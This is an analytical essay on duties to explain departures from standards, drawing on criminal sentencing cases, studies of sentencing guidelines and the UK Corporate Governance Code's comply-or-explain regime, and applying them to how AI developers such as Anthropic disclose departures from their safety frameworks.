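| Time in custody | 4 years | 6 years |
| Is the offender dangerous? | No | Yes, so 3 further years on licence |

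The judge took a third off O'Rourke's sentence for his guilty plea without explaining why, though the plea came too late for more than a quarter. The Court of Appeal could not think of a proper reason for the larger reduction. But it said it would not generally interfere with a sentence just because the credit for a plea was too generous, and it corrected the figure only because it was already quashing the sentence on other grounds.

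The judge also didn't explain why he had taken the reductions in the wrong order. The court considered the order harmless as long as a judge allows for its effect on the total. This judge hadn't, and the 16 months he took off at the end equalled two years off at the proper stage. The court found a reduction of that size unwarranted.

The Court of Appeal was much less forgiving about dangerousness. In law, an offender is dangerous if there is a significant risk that he will cause serious harm by committing further offences of certain kinds. The trial judge said only that he was "not driven to the conclusion" that O'Rourke was dangerous. The Court of Appeal said that it would be slow to disagree with a judge whose reasoning properly reflected the evidence, and that this put an "onus on the judge to explain" that reasoning. With no explanation to defer to, the court examined the psychiatric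 report and the facts of the offence for itself, and decided that O'Rourke was clearly dangerous.

Poor reasons do not automatically invalidate a sentence, but the judge loses the benefit of the doubt and the appeal court looks at the evidence afresh. If it finds the outcome defensible, the sentence will probably stand. In these cases, the court never quashed a sentence it thought right merely because the judge had explained it badly. An unexplained departure can also look like a mistake even when it was deliberate. In LCCSA's *R v Martin Terence Daiken* (2012), the starting point for robbery and burglary was too high under the guidelines. The judge could have gone above them for good reason, but nothing in his sentencing remarks suggested that he had meant to.

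This is a fairly mild sanction, and a judge who is confident of the result could get away with a thin explanation. But the court in *O'Rourke* did not ask for much, since it thought a skilful judge could usually explain a finding on dangerousness in a couple of sentences. Such an explanation might prevent a reference, because the Attorney General could see that the decision was reasonable.

The court also held that judges must give reasons for *not* passing a type of sentence that obviously called for consideration. A duty limited to departures would miss such decisions, as Halliwell's case showed. The equivalent for developers would be a duty to explain why they had not paused or restricted a model when test results made either step an obvious one to consider. The court further observed that later events test these decisions. If an offender whom a judge has found not to be dangerous goes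 on to commit a serious offence, there should be a record of the reasons for that finding. The same could apply to a model that a developer has judged safe to release.

### What the duty depends on

Judges must give their reasons in public, but other people write the guidelines, the law sets a test for departing from them, and the Court of Appeal can replace the sentence. The reasons would be much less useful without these other parts. If judges wrote their own guidelines, Wilson's judge could have lowered the starting point the week before and had nothing to explain. Without the interests-of-justice test, the Court of Appeal could check whether a judge had given a reason for departing, but would have no agreed way to judge whether the reason was good enough. Without the court, each judge would decide whether their own reasons met the test.

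Without reasons to rely on, the court had to redo the trial judge's work and reach its own view of O'Rourke from the evidence. It could do so only because the evidence was available. A reviewer of an AI developer's decision might have no such evidence unless the developer had to keep it and hand it over.

Someone must also have a motive to ask for a review. Offenders do when a sentence is too severe, and their appeals bring many such sentences to the court's attention. Nobody in the courtroom has both the motive and the power to challenge a lenient sentence, so Parliament gave that job to the Attorney General. A developer that departs from its safety framework is usually relaxing a restriction on itself, so it has no reason to appeal. The closer model for AI is therefore the lenient-sentence reference, in which an outsider who learns of a decision and thinks it too generous can send it to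 a reviewer.

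## Do judges follow guidelines more closely when they must explain departures?

Judges tend to follow guidelines more closely when the law obliges them to, but the evidence that a duty to explain departures changes their sentences on its own is much weaker. To test this well, researchers would need a court that already had guidelines and then started requiring reasons while everything else stayed the same. But legislators usually introduce a duty to give reasons along with new guidelines or a new release system, so researchers can measure only the combined effect. Virginia comes closest to a test of reasons alone, because its judges must explain departures in writing but a judge's failure to do so is not grounds for appeal.

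### Murder in England and Wales

The average minimum term for murder changed little in the years before the Criminal Justice Act 2003 and then rose by more than half. According to the Ministry of Justice, it was 165 months in 2000, 163 in 2003, 209 in 2009 and 252 (21 years) in 2021. These figures exclude time already spent on remand, so the full minimum term is usually a little longer.

We can't tell from these averages whether judges stick closely to the starting points, because the starting points went up. In 1997 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Bingham, had recommended 14 years for an average murder and 30 only in rare cases. According to Martin, an advisory panel suggested lower figures in 2002: 15 or 16 years for the more serious murders, 12 for those in the middle and eight or nine for the least serious. Schedule 21 then set 15 years for an ordinary murder and 30 for a long list of others.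 A judge who followed both the old guidance and the new Schedule perfectly would have passed much longer sentences after 2003.

The Act also transferred the decision from the Home Secretary to judges and required them to give reasons. Because the three changes came together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise. Measuring compliance would require the starting point and the final term in every case, but the published averages include only the final term.

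Some evidence suggests that the starting points mattered more than the duty to explain. The average term rose by another 35 months between 2009 and 2012, soon after Parliament introduced the 25-year starting point for murders with a knife taken to the scene. The duty to explain had not changed for years. Sentences for manslaughter also rose, from an average of 5.4 years in 2007 to 8.8 in 2017, although Schedule 21 does not apply to manslaughter. Martin attributes this rise to courts wanting to keep those sentences in proportion to the new terms for murder. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of cases may have changed and judges also had a general duty to give reasons for manslaughter sentences.

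For *Schedule 21 and Its Impact on the Law of Sentencing Homicide*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, Mawhinney (2015) studied judges' reasoning in every appeal against a murder sentence in the main series of sentencing law reports from 2003 to 2013. Mawhinney found that judges had increasingly worked within the Schedule, at least in how they structured their decisions, even though the Court of Appeal had told them early on that they were free not to follow it.

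But when the starting point was 30 years, the final term was usually between 25 and 30, even if the aggravating features seemed to warrant more. Mawhinney concluded that the Court of Appeal was treating 30 years as a ceiling. In *Clarke*, a group kidnapped a 17-year-old, tied him to a tree, poured petrol over him and set him alight. The trial judge started at 30 years and took off three because the offender was only about 20, and the Court of Appeal upheld the 27-year term. Mawhinney asked why the planning and the use of petrol had not increased the term. In *Connor*, a premeditated arson that killed two people, the term was 32 years.

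Some minimum terms were far below the starting point. The offender in *Healy* stabbed an acquaintance in the victim's home and took £10. The Court of Appeal agreed that this was a murder for gain, with a starting point of 30 years, but it cut the minimum term from 22 years to 20.

Mawhinney attributes the bunching to how the court uses aggravating features. It often relies on them to decide that a murder is of "particularly high seriousness", which leads to the 30-year starting point, and then doesn't count them again. Mawhinney argues that if a murder is of a type listed in the Schedule, that alone should determine the starting point, so that the other features can increase the term. The Attorney General made a similar argument in a 2012 reference, but the court rejected it and left a 25-year term in place.

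The thesis is limited as evidence about ordinary sentencing because most murder sentences never reach the law reports, and those that do may be unusual. Some of the bunching could also result from guilty pleas, since a full discount reduces a 30-year term to exactly 25. Mawhinney has a firm view of what Parliament intended, and a reader more worried about double counting might consider some of the same judgments correct.

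Even so, the thesis shows that judges can name the starting point and give reasons for leaving it, as the law requires, while the court that reviews them gradually changes what the starting point means. Averages could not have revealed this change. The duty to explain didn't prevent it, but Mawhinney could detect it only because the judges had stated their starting points.

### Other offences in the Crown Court

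For most other offences, English judges seem to depart from the guidelines rarely. The Sentencing Council surveyed Crown Court judges from October 2010 to March 2015 and found that more than nine in ten sentences for offences such as assault and burglary fell within the guideline range. Judges returned the survey form in only about 60 per cent of cases, and those who didn't return it may have been less willing to follow the guidelines.

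The bigger problem is that the offence ranges are wide. If a range ran from one year to twelve, two judges could sentence identical offenders to two years and eleven years, and both sentences would count in the survey as following the guideline. There is also no comparable survey from before 2010, when judges only had to consider the guidelines and explain departures. The high compliance rate therefore cannot show whether the stricter duty made any difference.

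### US federal courts after Booker

American federal judges are a useful case because they still had to explain their sentences after the guidelines stopped being binding. Section 3553(c) of title 18 of the US Code requires a federal judge to state the reasons for a sentence in open court, and to give a specific reason for going outside the guideline range. In 2003, when the guidelines were still binding, Congress also required judges to put those specific reasons in writing.

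In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were using them to increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. To remedy this, the court made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range and give written reasons for sentencing outside it.

Judges sentenced outside the guideline range more often after *Booker*. According to the US Sentencing Commission, roughly seven in ten sentences fell within the range shortly before the decision and about six in ten in the year after it. By the late 2010s, fewer than half did.

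Sentences also varied more between judges after *Booker*. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* (Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt, 2019) describes a study by the economist and law professor Crystal Yang of federal sentences between 2000 and 2009. Yang relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, which means harsh and lenient judges should get similar defendants. A defendant assigned to a judge one standard deviation harsher than average could expect an extra 2.8 months in prison before *Booker* and an extra 5.9 months afterwards.

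So a duty to write down reasons was not enough to keep federal judges within the range once they were no longer obliged to follow it. The duty may still have slowed their move away from the range, but we can't know how far they would have moved without it. Some of the change was also outside their control, because prosecutors ask for many of the sentences below the range, often when a defendant has helped them with another case. The Supreme Court also weakened appeal courts' review in 2007 by telling them to defer more to trial judges.

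### Alabama's two steps

Alabama moved in the opposite direction, from no guidelines to voluntary ones and then to stricter ones. Until 2006 its judges could choose any sentence the criminal statutes allowed. The state then introduced worksheets for many offences, which scored the crime and the offender's record and produced a recommended range. Judges had to state on the record that they had considered the worksheet, but they could ignore its recommendation without penalty, and usually nobody could appeal.

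In October 2013 the legislature made the guidelines "presumptive" for many non-violent offences, which meant judges had to follow the recommendation unless they could identify an aggravating or mitigating circumstance. This is close to the English rule for offences other than murder.

Edwards and colleagues analysed 221,934 sentences that 355 Alabama judges passed between 2002 and 2015. They compared the change in sentences for offences with guidelines against the change for offences that never had them. Average sentences fell by about seven months after the voluntary guidelines took effect, and by almost two years when the guidelines became presumptive. Alabama wanted the guidelines to reduce prison overcrowding, so we would expect sentences to get shorter if judges were paying attention to them. Differences in sentences between judges, and between black and white defendants, also shrank.

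The voluntary guidelines most clearly affected judges of middling severity, while the presumptive guidelines most affected those who had previously been the harshest. If AI developers behaved in the same way, a weak duty would influence companies that were already fairly careful more than those that most needed it.

The Alabama study is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because it follows the same judges in the same state. But its comparison group is made up of rather different crimes, including some sexual offences against children, and sentences for those might have changed differently anyway. The second step also required judges both to follow the guidelines and to justify departures, so the large drop in 2013 shows the combined effect of the two requirements.

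### Virginia: reasons without an appeal

Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but the state code requires judges to confirm on the record that they have reviewed them and to file a written explanation of any sentence above or below them (Justia, *2023 Code of Virginia*, 2023). The completed worksheets go into the case record, where the public can inspect them. However, a judge's failure to follow these rules is "not reviewable on appeal", according to FindLaw's text of the same section.

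Virginia judges mostly stay within the guidelines. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that judges agreed with the guidelines in 81.4 per cent of 17,867 cases in the year to June 2025, went below them in 9.6 per cent and went above them in 9 per cent. The rate of agreement has been around 80 per cent for more than a decade. It was 75 per cent in the first report on the current system, according to the Roanoke Times' *Judges' Sentencing Compliance Rate 75%* (1996), but that first report covered fewer than a fifth of the serious violent cases.

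A large part of this agreement probably has causes other than the requirement to give reasons, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that reasons can work without a reviewer. Virginia based its recommendations for non-violent offenders on the time that similar offenders had actually served before 1995. Judges will mostly comply with a guideline that describes what courts already do, even if they never look at it. The ranges are also broad, and judges use that latitude. When the guidelines recommended more than six months and the judge stayed within the range, 76 per cent of sentences were below the midpoint.

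Virginia's rate of agreement also depends on what the state counts as agreement. A sentence that misses the guideline range by up to 5 per cent can count. If the guidelines recommend an alternative to prison for a low-risk offender, either that alternative or the ordinary prison sentence counts as agreement.

The most important change to how agreement is counted came in July 2021. Judges can now lower the bottom of the range if the defendant gave substantial assistance, accepted responsibility or expressed remorse. A range of two to five years becomes zero to five, so a sentence with no prison time agrees with the guidelines. A range of four to eight years becomes two to eight. In the 2025 figures, judges used this power in 17.8 per cent of cases, and in just over half of those the sentence would otherwise have counted as a departure.

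Without the 2021 change, the same sentences would have given an agreement rate of about 72 per cent. The change is defensible, since there are good reasons to be lenient to someone who accepts responsibility. But Virginia altered the standard, so judges whose sentences now counted as agreeing with the guidelines no longer had a departure to explain. Comparisons of rates from before and after 2021 need to allow for that.

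Judges' written reasons are of mixed quality. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission could not work out the judge's reason in 337 cases below the guidelines and 284 above them. Its report gives two totals for departures, 3,326 and 3,601, but on either count more than one departure in six had no discernible reason. The most common explanation in both directions was that the judge had accepted a plea agreement, which at least shows where the sentence came from. Another common explanation for lenient sentences was "judicial discretion", which is boilerplate because it shows only that the judge was allowed to depart.

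An appeal court could have asked for a better explanation. Virginia's Commission can't, but it reads judges' reasons when it considers whether to revise the guidelines, which gives judges some incentive to write useful ones. If many judges depart for the same good reason, the guidelines may need to change.

Even with the duty to explain, agreement with the guidelines varies a lot across Virginia. Judges around Arlington agreed with them in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 89.7 per cent around Radford. Agreement with a separate set of guidelines, for people who break the conditions of probation, was only 55 per cent over several years from 2014, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *VCSC Newsletter Spring 2022* (2022). The same courts used both sets, so the low rate probably has a lot to do with what the probation guidelines recommended.

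The time before the current system doesn't offer a clean comparison either, because Virginia made several changes at once in 1995. According to an evaluation by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), the state abolished parole, reduced the time that prisoners could earn off for good behaviour, increased prison sentences for violent and repeat offenders, and revised its existing voluntary guidelines.

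### Comparing states with and without guidelines

The law professor John Pfaff made the best-known attempt to measure the effect of voluntary guidelines. In *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely* (2006), he compared 14 states between 1989 and 2000, using records of people sent to prison. During that period, Virginia and Missouri adopted voluntary guidelines, and Ohio and Michigan adopted binding ones.

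Pfaff measured how far each sentence was from the state's average for the same offence in the same year. If the average sentence for arson was ten years, a three-year sentence and a 17-year sentence would both be seven years from the average. Guidelines that made judges more consistent should reduce these distances. The table gives his results for violent crime.

| States and method | Voluntary guidelines | Binding guidelines |
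|---|---|---|
| All 14 states | 35% less variation | 57% less |
| Only the four that changed their rules | 9% less, but could be chance | 39% less |
| All 14, allowing for earlier trends | 9% less, but could be chance | 18% less |
| Only the four, allowing for earlier trends | 2% more, but could be chance | 14% less |

When Pfaff allowed for earlier trends, he could no longer distinguish the effect of voluntary guidelines on violent crime from chance. This adjustment is important because sentences may already have been getting more consistent before a state adopted guidelines, which would then get credit for the existing trend. The effect of binding guidelines also shrank but remained statistically significant. For property crime, the effect of voluntary guidelines was never significant. Writers who cite Pfaff usually give the more encouraging first row, where voluntary guidelines look more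 than half as effective as binding ones.

Pfaff's results also depend heavily on the start date he chooses for Virginia. The state first adopted statewide voluntary guidelines in 1991, but Pfaff dates them from 1995, when it narrowed the ranges. For an armed robbery of a home by someone with no record, the gap between the top and bottom of the range fell from over ten years to just over three. Pfaff has a fair case that the early guidelines were too loose to test. But if he uses 1991 instead, the estimate for violent crime falls from 10.3 months to 7.2 across all 14 states, and from 4.7 months to 0.7 in the four that changed their rules. Narrowing the ranges seems to have mattered more than having guidelines, which is discouraging for any standard of loose commitments.

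The data also lack offenders' previous convictions, which are among the main reasons sentences differ. They leave out everyone who avoided prison, and nearly half the records for violent crime come from California. Most importantly for a duty to explain, Pfaff compares voluntary guidelines with no guidelines, and does not test whether requiring reasons changes the effect of voluntary guidelines.

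Pfaff suggests three reasons judges might follow a guideline they are free to ignore. The guideline could give them useful information, since a judge who wants to be consistent may not remember, or even know, what sentences similar offenders received. Judges could also fear that if they ignore voluntary guidelines, the legislature will make them binding, as Maryland's legislature threatened to do but never did. Finally, judges could be thinking of their careers. In Virginia, the legislature appoints judges and decides whether to keep them, and it may prefer those who follow its guidelines.

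The last explanation makes Virginia a weaker test of whether written reasons work without appeal. No court reviews the reasons, but the legislators who decide whether to reappoint a judge can see how often that judge departs. AI developers don't depend on a legislature for reappointment, so written reasons with no appeal might influence them less than they influence Virginia's judges, unless somebody else whose opinion the developers cared about read the explanations.

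### When having to explain improves a decision

Psychologists have studied the effect of having to give reasons more directly, by telling some people but not others that they will have to justify a judgement. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in 1999 and found that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People need to know that they will have to explain themselves before they make up their minds. They also think harder if they don't know what their audience wants to hear, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and how they reach the decision rather than about a particular outcome.

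Under other conditions, accountability can make people's judgements worse. If people already know the opinion of those they must answer to, many save effort by agreeing with it. If they learn only after making a decision that they must explain it, they tend to look for arguments in its favour, and may become more confident in a mistake. Accountability can also lead people to give weight to irrelevant details, because they try to take account of everything they have been told.

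A judge setting a minimum term works under most of the helpful conditions. The judge knows about the duty to explain before the hearing, and the Court of Appeal is a well-informed audience with an obvious right to ask. Virginia's judges also know about their duty in advance, but the guidelines tell them what their audience prefers. They may follow the guidelines because that is easiest, without thinking harder about the case, which would improve compliance but might not lead to better sentences.

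Most of the experiments involved individuals, often students, making small decisions in a laboratory, so they don't show how much a duty to explain departures would change what judges or companies do. They do suggest that the timing of the explanation matters. An AI developer that had to explain a departure to an expert regulator before releasing a model might notice a weakness in its argument while it could still run another test. If the explanation were due a month after release, the developer's staff would be defending a decision they had already acted on.

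## Does a duty to explain work on companies?

A duty to explain seems to make companies follow a standard more often, but it is much less effective at getting useful reasons from them when they don't. Most of the evidence comes from the UK Corporate Governance Code, which describes how listed companies should organise their boards. The system relies on shareholders, rather than an appeal court, to judge companies' explanations, but shareholders have often paid more attention to whether a company complies, or to its share price, than to its reasons.

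### How the Code works

The Code began after a run of British corporate scandals, including those at Polly Peck, the bank BCCI and Robert Maxwell's companies. The London Stock Exchange and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees company reporting, set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Its 1992 report included a code of best practice and asked companies to say whether they complied and, if not, why. According to Board Agenda, William Kay, a Financial Times journalist, soon named this system "comply-or-explain", and more than 50 countries have copied the Code.

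One of Cadbury's original rules was that the same person should not be both chairman and chief executive. The chairman runs the board, which supervises the chief executive, so anyone who does both jobs is partly supervising themselves. But a rule that suits most companies can be bad for some. For example, a rule that boards should set up a small committee to oversee the audit is pointless if the whole board has only four members.

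The present Code therefore has two layers. Its principles are broad, and every company must apply them and explain how. Its provisions, such as the nine-year limit on a chair's time on the board, are more specific, and companies may depart from them. The duty to explain comes from the UK Listing Rules, which bind companies whose shares trade on the exchange. Flockhart points out in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting* that these rules require a company to disclose that it has not complied with a provision. A company can therefore lawfully keep its chair for 15 years, as long as it discloses this.

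The rules are much less specific about how good the explanation must be. Shrives, who scored companies' explanations on seven qualities, notes that no regulations cover their content, which leaves "shareholders and others" to judge them. The FRC reads a sample of annual reports each year and publishes general findings, but it does not rule on each company's reasons. Market discipline takes the place of the Court of Appeal, since shareholders who dislike an explanation can complain to the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

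In a green paper, the European Commission proposed that regulators should instead decide whether an explanation was adequate. CFA Institute's *To Comply or Not to Comply* (2012) objected that this would lead to more prescriptive rules and weaken shareholders' rights. The institute represents investment professionals, so it was defending its own members' role, but shareholders do have a fair claim to judge how their company is run.

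### How often companies explain themselves

*Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large listed non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. It found that compliance rose, but that companies often gave standard explanations when they did not comply. An earlier version of the paper (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005) has the detailed figures.

The researchers checked each company's annual reports against eight provisions and found just under 1,600 departures. They sorted the explanations into three groups:

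- **None.** The company departed from the provision and gave no reason, which broke the rules as well as the spirit of the Code. This happened in 17 per cent of departures.
- **General.** The company gave a reason that contained nothing particular to its own circumstances. Rentokil Initial, for instance, wrote in 1998 that long contracts for its directors were "in the best interests of the company".
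- **Specific.** The company gave details that a reader could check. GlaxoSmithKline explained in 2002 that it kept long notice periods for executives partly to protect its intellectual property.

Companies most often gave general explanations, which are boilerplate. For a typical provision, they gave no reason for two in ten departures, a general reason for six and a specific reason for two. They did better on the provision that asked boards to name a senior independent director, to whom shareholders could take concerns about the chair. More than 40 per cent of the explanations for departing from it were specific.

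Sorting explanations like this takes some judgement, but the test is simple enough for someone else to repeat. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not assess whether a specific reason made business sense, so a company could pass with a detailed but bad argument.

Specific reasons made up a larger share of explanations after 2001, at least partly because the companies with the worst explanations started complying sooner than the rest. Individual companies hardly ever improved their explanations. Most repeated the same one year after year until they complied. Companies that stopped complying usually gave no reason. Only one of these in the sample gave a specific reason that went beyond a temporary difficulty such as a sudden resignation.

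For three of the eight provisions, including the one that at least a third of directors should come from outside management, companies departed without explanation more often than they gave a specific explanation. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues suggested that making two of these provisions compulsory would do little harm, since at least 95 per cent of companies already complied and the others rarely had a good reason not to. Lawmakers could sort a safety framework's commitments in the same way, and allow departures only from commitments that developers turn out to have good reasons to depart from.

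Later surveys rated companies' explanations more favourably. The FRC's *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) cites the accountants Grant Thornton, who found that half of the 350 largest listed companies complied fully and that two thirds of the others explained themselves in meaningful detail. Explanations may have improved since the earlier research, but Grant Thornton may also have had a lower standard for "meaningful" than the academics had for "specific". The FRC itself reviewed about 60 annual reports and found that only a minority of explanations were "rather perfunctory".

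### Do shareholders read the reasons?

In 2004 the supermarket chain Morrison had no outside directors, no audit committee and no formal committee to set directors' pay. It departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied, and explained these departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders seem not to have minded while the business did well. Then Morrison bought a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed quickly by three more. Over the next year its shares did almost 40 per cent worse than the index of leading companies. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first outside director in March 2005 and four more by September.

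Shareholders got the company to correct its departures, but only after losing a lot of money. They pressed it to comply and do not appear to have asked for better reasons.

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, found signs of the same attitude elsewhere. They looked at companies among the 100 largest that had departed from the Code year after year, and found a "prima facie link" between share price performance and investors' tolerance of these departures. Investors seemed to rely on the share price because it is harder to work out whether a company's own arrangement is better than the Code's. The evidence is suggestive and comes from a small group of companies. Some of the tolerance may also have been reasonable, since good results count in management's favour. But good results are a poor guide to a risk that hasn't materialised yet, and Morrison's looked fine until the summer of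 2004.

Investors might have earned more if they had read the explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared two imaginary portfolios, one of companies that complied or gave specific reasons, and the other of companies that gave general reasons or none. The first returned about 5 per cent a year more than the second, and over 12 per cent more after adjusting for company size and how cheaply the shares were priced. A gap that large is hard to believe in full. The comparison covers less than six years, including a stock market crash, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not allow for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. If even part of the gap is real, the explanations contained useful information about how well companies were run, and most investors were ignoring it.

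### What a good explanation contains

In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the FRC asks companies, when they explain a departure, to set out the background, give a convincing reason, consider the risks and how to reduce them, state whether and when they will comply, and write in a way that readers can understand and find persuasive. The European Commission's 2014 recommendation on corporate governance reporting includes many of the same criteria, but adds that companies should describe how they made the decision to depart.

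Suppose a company called Marlow has kept its chair for eleven years. It could write that it was keeping the chair "to retain their skills and experience", a phrase from a real explanation that the FRC criticises as vague. The table shows what a better explanation might include.

| What to explain | Who asks for it | What Marlow might write |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Both | "Provision 19 limits a chair to nine years. Ours has served for eleven." |
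| Reason | Both | "She is negotiating the sale of our largest division, and a new chair would have to start again." |
| How the company decided | Commission | "The other directors agreed this in March, without her in the room." |
| Risks | FRC | "After eleven years she may be too close to the chief executive to challenge him." |
| Alternative measure | Both | "Another independent director now leads his annual appraisal." |
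| Duration | Both | "She will leave when the sale closes, or in June 2027 if that is sooner." |

Most of these statements commit Marlow to something shareholders can check later. If the chair is still there in July 2027, either the explanation was wrong or the board has changed its mind, and Marlow has something new to explain. The Commission's extra question is useful because the answer shows whether the board considered the matter beforehand or found a justification only when writing the annual report.

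A company can meet these criteria and still depart from the Code for years. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) gives an example of a strong explanation for not having an external review of the board's performance, which the Code recommends at least every three years. The company had been due to have one in 2021. It considered the matter each year and decided that, with so many changes of director, an external review would be of limited benefit. It ran internal reviews instead, with the help of an outside survey, and promised to decide on a method for 2025. The explanation is clear, specific and probably honest, but the company had put off an external review for at least three years running and still hadn't promised to have one. Readers can use the criteria to judge whether a company has explained itself properly, but somebody still has to decide whether the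 reason is good enough.

Readers also need to be able to check the facts. Fasterling and Duhamel (2009), in *Le Comply or explain*, argue that the system is more likely to produce exaggeration than a useful exchange of information, because outsiders can do so little to verify what companies write. This may be too pessimistic about the Code, since anyone can find out how long a chair has served. Verification would be a more serious problem if a developer wrote that its internal tests had made an external one unnecessary.

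### Is high compliance a success?

Defenders of the Code can point to large changes in how companies behave. In 1998 only 35 per cent of the companies that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied limited executives' notice periods to a year, as the Code recommended. That figure had risen to 80 per cent by 2004. Executives with long notice periods get larger payoffs when they are sacked, so many directors had a personal reason to resist this change. The share of companies with a senior independent director rose from 57 to 92 per cent.

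There is no comparison group, so some of the rise in compliance might have happened without the Code. Investors were worried about governance after the American companies Enron and WorldCom collapsed in 2001 and 2002. But compliance rose most on these two provisions, which were new or much stricter in the 1998 version, so the Code probably caused some of the rise.

The objection is that companies comply to avoid attention, whether or not the provision suits them. The FRC (2026) itself acknowledged this when it published its new guidance in March 2026, saying that companies and investors had become suspicious of departures, and that companies declared full compliance even where another approach would serve shareholders better.

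Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues (2010), in *Flexible or Not*, found a similar attitude in 48 interviews, mostly with company secretaries and lawyers at large British and German companies. Pressure to conform, some of it imagined, had made full compliance the norm, and interviewees treated most of the rules almost as law. Companies can also comply without changing anything. Sanderson and colleagues give the example of a code that tells a company to set an age limit for its directors, which the company could satisfy by setting the limit at 99.

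The FRC found that several companies went further and reported full compliance although they had clearly departed from at least one provision. It points out that a reader who notices may wonder what else in the annual report is inaccurate.

The FRC's recent figures are hard to read as either success or failure. In its annual reviews of 100 companies' reports, the number disclosing a departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The fall from 63 to 28 is too big to be an accident of sampling. Some of the decline since 2022 reflects a real change, because many companies used to depart from a provision that executives' pension contributions should match those of the workforce, and by 2025 only three did. Some of it may also be due to companies not disclosing their departures.

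The number of companies departing from a provision then rose to 39 in 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's length of service and the annual review of the board. This was the first review under a new version of the Code and the first in which the FRC examined smaller companies separately. Smaller companies departed slightly more often. The FRC welcomed the increase as a sign that companies were using the Code's flexibility.

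The FRC's view of the explanations has also varied. FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes the 2023 review as finding unexplained departures and boilerplate. The FRC (2025) said in November that explanations were increasingly clear and specific to the company. A year later, more than 30 years after Cadbury, it called their quality "inconsistent" and was still asking companies for better reasons.

For AI safety, complying to avoid scrutiny would often be a good result, because a developer that ran a test only to avoid explaining why it had skipped it would still have run the test. The FRC worries about reluctant compliance because many of the Code's provisions don't suit every company. A developer probably has fewer good reasons to skip testing whether its model can help with biological weapons. But the pressure to comply with the Code works because companies don't write it. AI developers write their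 own safety frameworks, so a developer that dislikes explaining itself could write one that is easier to comply with.

### When someone else bears the harm

If Marlow's chair fails to challenge a reckless chief executive, its shareholders lose money, so they have a reason to read the explanation. They also have the power to act on it. A departure from a safety framework is different, because most of the people it could hurt own no shares in the developer. If somebody uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, the patients can't vote against the developer's directors.

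Shareholders would still bear some of the cost, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. For small or moderate harms, that might be enough to make them careful. It is a weaker incentive to prevent the extreme harms that safety frameworks cover, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could delay a model's release to finish a safety test, at a cost of $200 million. Releasing the model without finishing the test would add a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage and destroys the company.

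| | Average loss from skipping the test | Saving from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $100 million (a thousandth of $100 billion) | $200 million |
| Everyone, including shareholders | About $1 billion (a thousandth of $1 trillion) | $200 million |

Skipping the test leaves the shareholders $100 million better off and society as a whole about $800 million worse off. Even if the developer explained all this honestly under every one of the FRC's headings, the shareholders would have a financial reason to approve. Shareholders who understood the figures might also press a more cautious developer to depart from its framework.

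Delay makes the problem worse. Companies explain departures from the Code in their annual reports, so shareholders may read in March 2027 about something that happened in January 2026. They can still argue then about a chair who plans to stay for years, but an AI developer's explanation would come much too late to stop a model's release if it took that long.

Sanderson and colleagues concluded that companies' willingness to follow a code depends partly on "interested and relevant monitors". The public has an interest in monitoring safety frameworks but usually lacks the information and power to do so. Shareholders have the power but share only part of that interest. The Commission's idea that regulators should judge explanations met resistance because it would have taken the decision away from the people whose money was at risk. That objection is much weaker when the main risk falls on people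 other than investors.

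## What happens now when an AI developer departs from its framework?

An AI developer usually decides for itself whether it has departed from its safety framework, whether to tell the public and what reasons to give. Anthropic and OpenAI have procedures for staff to report violations, and each has promised to disclose certain changes to its safeguards. But across four episodes between 2024 and 2026, only Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short, and it did so in one. Outsiders raised the other three episodes by comparing a company's conduct with its published promises.

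### What developers promise to do about departures

At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer handles possible violations. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report a violation anonymously, and can send the report to a different executive instead. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action, keep a record and update its board every quarter. If it finds that a report is true and involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but "may" notify the public.

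The Officer also makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means, so one person can decide both what Anthropic promised and whether it kept the promise. The procedure used to depend on the Officer even more. In December 2025, all reports went to the Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the Officer, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies. Anthropic (2026) has since added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. A report about the Officer must now reach at least one board member.

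These channels help Anthropic detect its own departures, but they don't oblige it to explain them to outsiders. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing the precautions it has in place. Its nearest equivalent to a comply-or-explain duty is a commitment to either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. It must then discuss what the deviations meant for overall risk, even if they were temporary.

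A judge has to explain much more than Anthropic does. Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy, and it has to discuss their effect on risk but not why they happened. Disclosure may also come late. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March and switches off one of its filters for two weeks from 10 March. The public might not hear about it until the start of September, too late to influence the decision.

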